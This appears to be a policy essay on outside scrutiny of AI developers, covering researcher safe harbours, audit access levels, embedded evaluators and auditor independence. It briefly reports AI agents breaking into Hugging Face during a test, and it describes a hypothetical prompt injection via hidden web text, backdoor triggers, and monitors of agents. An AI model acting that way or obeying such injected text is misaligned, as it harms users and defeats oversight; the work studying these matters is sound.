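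X also sued Media Matters, which had reported that large companies' advertisements appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manipulated its feed to produce those pairings and that almost nobody else had seen them. X accepted that the pairings had appeared, so the dispute was mainly about severity. A validator could have tested how often ordinary users saw them. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 while fighting the case.

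### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify), according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Musk. The nonprofits called them too broad and a form of intimidation.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, received a subpoena from OpenAI in August, and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another addressed to him personally. In a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin called this the most stressful period of his professional life and said Encode had three full-time employees.

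OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his account. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, criticized the subpoenas in a public post. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

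OpenAI could legitimately ask whether a rival had secretly paid for the criticism, since readers would want to know. But it could have limited its questions to money and instructions from Musk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, another of the nonprofits, says OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Journalists' sources might reasonably stop talking to a group that might be forced to hand over such messages.

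The suspicion also looks weak in Johnston's case, because his group had been harsher on Musk's AI company, xAI, than on OpenAI. He says in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena. A subpoena can seriously harm a small group whatever the sender intended, though none of this proves that OpenAI meant to silence anyone.

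A promise not to sue researchers wouldn't have prevented these subpoenas, because they came from a case against someone else. A stronger promise would limit what a developer can demand from its critics in any lawsuit. Disclosure statements would also help, because a critic who has already named her funders can more easily argue that a broad demand is unnecessary.

### What safe harbours promise

The 2024 proposal included a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits. It also included a technical one, under which a developer would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, so that developers didn't choose only friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that a developer not be the sole judge of good faith.

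None of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection at the time. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). As of late 2026, adopting it was voluntary. Companies that adopt it promise to waive some of their terms of service, not to sue researchers, and to support them if a third party sues. The promise covers only a company's own systems. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and can't withdraw protection afterwards.

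Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 falls short of that. Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and the policy doesn't cover what its models say. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge reports within three business days and never to stop researchers from telling other companies about similar flaws. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and false answers from its policy on security vulnerabilities, and asks people to report them elsewhere.

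Developers that sign the EU code agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who test their models and publish the results. Evaluators must meet five conditions, including protecting users' data and not using their findings as threats. The developers set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a stranger with an ordinary account might not be protected.

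The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as CyberScoop notes. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it isn't clear whether "security" research includes testing a model for bias or bad medical advice. Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 for studies of bias in AI, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024.

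### Should interested critics qualify?

Current wording leaves many interested outsiders unsure whether they are protected. HackerOne protects people who access a system "solely" for good-faith testing and use the results "primarily" to promote security or safety. Bounty hunters work for money, so "solely" presumably doesn't exclude everyone who hopes to be paid. A short seller who uses her results to push down a share price has a weaker claim to protection. Anthropic requires that testing be done for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic, and she could not honestly claim that.

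The EU code defines an independent party as one that does not depend financially on the developer and is not controlled by it. A rival or a short seller might meet that definition, but the developer's selection criteria could still exclude them.

The best argument for opening a safe harbour to interested critics is that it can give them a reason to behave well. If it covers only people with no stake, a short seller gains nothing by protecting users' data or giving notice. A test that exposes a real leak is also just as useful whoever pays for it. Longpre and colleagues cite an argument that protection should depend on how researchers behave rather than who they are.

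On the other hand, a lawsuit is one of the few penalties a short seller can face for lying. A rival could also use research as cover for copying a model's abilities, and an extortionist could demand money to keep a fault secret.

These objections don't require excluding everyone with an interest. A safe harbour can protect testing without protecting false statements, market manipulation or threats. A critic who tests a model through an ordinary account, discloses her bet and accepts the freeze should not face a ban or a hacking claim. If she then invents results, the developer can still sue her for defamation. A limit on the number of prompts would let rivals test for leaks but make it hard for them to collect enough answers to train another model.

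### An invented report, from intake to correction

Suppose Tarnside Research has a $2 million short position in Velling, a listed developer. It finds that hidden text on a web page can make Velling's travel-booking agent reveal a user's passport number. It claims that every traveller who uses the agent is at risk.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Tarnside submits its report and declares its position, which the channel freezes. |
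| 2 March | An automated rerun produces a leak in 14 of 20 trials. |
| 3–5 March | Using invented passports, the validator gets leaks in 31 of 50 trials, but none on 300 ordinary travel sites. An agent made by Pellard, another developer, leaks in 9 of 50 trials. |
| 8 March | After both developers promise not to sue over the testing, the channel sends them the evidence and sets a deadline of 22 March. |
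| 16 March | Velling reports a fix and says it knows of no real victims. Pellard asks for more time, and the channel moves the date for both to 25 March. |
| 24 March | The validator finds no leaks in 50 new trials of each agent. |
| 25 March | After the stock market closes, the channel publishes the report with both replies. |
| 31 March | Tarnside can close its position at a profit. |
| 12 April | Velling finds in its logs that real websites collected 212 users' passport numbers. The channel corrects Velling's reply and alerts its readers. |

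The existence claim held up. On 25 March the severity claim looked badly exaggerated. The logs later showed that some people had been harmed, but far fewer than Tarnside had suggested. The retests don't prove that the fixes are complete, because 50 trials without a leak are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

Tarnside probably made less money this way. Suppose Velling's shares had fallen 3% by 31 March, compared with the 7% fall Tarnside could have expected if it had published without notice on 1 March. It would earn $60,000 instead of $140,000, and pay about $5,000 to borrow the shares for the extra month. If the safe harbour cut its expected legal costs from $50,000 to $10,000, it would end up with $45,000 instead of $90,000. The channel would need to offer a reward of at least $45,000 to make giving notice as profitable as publishing without it, and more if Tarnside disliked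 the risk of holding its position for another month.

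## What to leave to appointed auditors

In the invented case of Velling's travel-booking agent, six weeks passed before anyone knew that real websites had collected users' passport numbers. The evidence was in Velling's logs, which neither the short seller nor the channel's validator could see. An appointed auditor could have seen them, though the developer could revoke her access if she upset it.

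### What each level of access reveals

Outsiders usually test only the released product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with three deeper kinds of access.

| Access | What the tester can use | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers | Faults that show up in the answers to the prompts someone tried |
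| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Prompts that break the model, with less guesswork |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Rare failures, and dangerous abilities that the model normally keeps hidden |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results and details of how people use the model | Where a fault came from, and whether the developer's precautions make sense |

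Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase of three words, each from a list of 10,000. There are a trillion such phrases, so a tester who tries a million of them has a one in a million chance of finding the right one. White-box access lets her search the model's internal calculations instead of guessing phrases, though it doesn't guarantee success.

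Retraining can also show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to reveal it. If a small amount of extra training makes a model give instructions for producing a poison, the model probably already had the knowledge.

Casper and colleagues add that a black-box tester can't distinguish a model's own behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which is paid to test AI models and benefits from deeper access.

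Outsiders have white-box access to models that developers release for download, such as DeepSeek's, but they can't see the training data or the developer's internal tests.

No test of a finished product can cover what happens before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outside evaluators usually receive a model. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when METR began its three-week test of the monitoring systems. An outsider with an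 ordinary account could not have discovered that gap. OpenAI has since started to monitor those runs.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Access is of little use if the auditor doesn't report what she finds. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

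They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

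Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they missed almost nine in ten. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

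The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because nearly all of them began at the same time. A simple example suggests why they might work well together. Suppose an auditor expects $2 million in future profit from a developer and thinks a harsh report has a 30% chance of ending the relationship. Softening the report then saves her an expected $600,000. If being caught would cost her $1 million, softening pays if the chance of being caught is below 60%. Random assignment removes most of the gain from pleasing the developer, and repeated measurements raise the chance of being caught.

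Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. An engineer can check a chimney reading by going back with the same instrument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether a model might do so, which makes it harder to penalize a dishonest auditor.

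### The arrangements of late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

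OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations, each with a more limited task.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it handles them | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions of sensitive material |
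| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's control, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, and staff's statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
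| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations during training | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the findings appear. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, which gives attackers nothing to use.

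Transluce describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reporting to the committee is a useful safeguard against managers who hide bad news, but the committee belongs to the organization under review.

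Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

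Critics told NPR that the program falls well short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. One assessor, Apollo, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

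Von Arx's objection is serious because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. If so, a report that finds no sign of sabotage would be weak evidence that there was none.

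The US government is putting some pressure on companies to hire outside auditors. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The auditors will start before there are minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which aren't due until 31 January 2027. If the companies choose and pay the auditors themselves, the arrangement will also resemble the old system in Gujarat.

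### How independent the evaluators have been

METR's record so far looks much better than that of Gujarat's old auditors. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, a mistake an outsider would have struggled to find. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research.

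In both reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and it may well have been right. The harder test will come when an evaluator thinks a model is dangerous and the developer doesn't.

METR also took no payment for its assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator known for its inside access still has a lot to lose if developers stop inviting it. Goodfire may have a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

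Redactions are a separate problem. Under earlier terms Anthropic could veto a METR review altogether, but it removed nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

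That reason is plausible, and METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Another expert who could see the hidden evidence might narrow that range or reject it.

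Someone other than the developer should therefore let a second team see the full evidence and repeat a random part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If an auditor got ten of 50 test results wrong, a team that repeated ten at random would come across at least one error about 92% of the time.

### Proposals for better auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. Auditors would examine whole companies, including how those companies use unreleased models and make safety decisions, and would state how much confidence each audit deserves. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, but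 at the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and with waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US accounting firms. Audit findings would expire when a model changed enough to invalidate them. Otherwise, a hospital might rely on an audit of a version it no longer uses.

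Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or an AI insurance company, all of which could gain work from these proposals. The Gujarat results support the proposals on auditor independence, whoever makes them. The results give less support to certifying auditors' expertise, since Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when their incentives changed.

A second proposal, from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), is for a government to set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and require each AI company to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving those results. This could keep up with AI better than detailed legislation, but companies might choose the most lenient regulator. The government would then have to notice the leniency and withdraw that regulator's licence,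 which is difficult if the harm is rare or takes years to appear. Assigning regulators at random would reduce the problem, although there may be too few qualified organizations for the choice to be meaningfully random.

Insurance could take the choice of auditor away from the developer. In 2002, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that insurers cover investors' losses from false company accounts and hire the auditors. An insurer that has to pay for an AI model's failures would also want an accurate audit, at least for the losses its policy covers.

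Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million, and an audit costing $300,000 would halve the chance of a failure. If the failure has a 1% chance each year and would cost $80 million, the audit saves the insurer an expected $400,000, so it is worth buying. If the failure has a 0.1% chance and would cost $10 billion, the audit saves the public an expected $5 million but saves the insurer only $50,000. Insurance therefore suits ordinary failures, such as leaks and bad advice, much better than catastrophes, for which governments would have to require audits.

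### How an outside critique can start an inside check

Appointed auditors can't examine everything, and outsiders can tell them where to look. This happened at the payments company Wirecard, though it took years. Its auditor, EY, approved its accounts for years while short sellers and the *Financial Times* accused the company of wrongdoing. In early 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new short positions in Wirecard's shares. After the newspaper published internal documents that October, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify much of the company's past profit. Two months later EY refused to sign the latest accounts, €1.9 billion turned out to be missing, and Wirecard collapsed.

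The outsiders didn't have the bank records needed to settle the question. EY could have obtained them but had not checked them properly. An auditor of an AI model could similarly have all the access it needs and still fail to look in the right place until an outsider points to it.

The hospital with the leaking AI assistant couldn't settle two of the vendor's claims, that the developer had trained the model on real records and that it had known about the leak for months. An auditor with access to the training data and the developer's internal bug reports could investigate both. The check might work like this:

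1. An independent tester reproduces the leak, so that a rival can't tie up the auditor with invented complaints.
2. The reporting channel sends the auditor the claims that outsiders can't settle.
3. Within 30 days, the auditor searches the training data, the bug reports and the logs of real conversations.
4. She publishes an answer to each claim, or says which records the developer wouldn't show her.

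The auditor's contract must leave time for questions that nobody foresaw when it was written. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months. Reserving a fifth of that would leave almost five person-months.

Public bodies have to step in when a company won't cooperate or someone has to impose a penalty. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Outsiders can run such tests, but they have no power to order a company to stop making a claim.

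The table assigns each task to whoever has the necessary access and the least reason to hide the answer.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking hidden safety practices, such as whether a developer monitors its training runs | Appointed auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | They need internal records and conversations with staff, and a developer could punish an auditor it had chosen |
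| Finding faults in public products | Outsiders, including interested critics | Anyone with an account can look, and the developer can't limit what they test |
| Challenging false marketing claims | Outsiders run the tests, and a public body rules on the claim | Testing may need only the product, but stopping the claim takes legal power |
| Checking revenue claims | Financial auditors, with the SEC investigating suspected fraud | They can obtain contracts and bank records; short sellers can point out where customers' or suppliers' records disagree |
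| Finding auditors' own errors | A public body that repeats a random sample of audits, with outsiders free to report contradictions | The auditor and the developer would both be embarrassed by an error, so neither has much reason to look for one |
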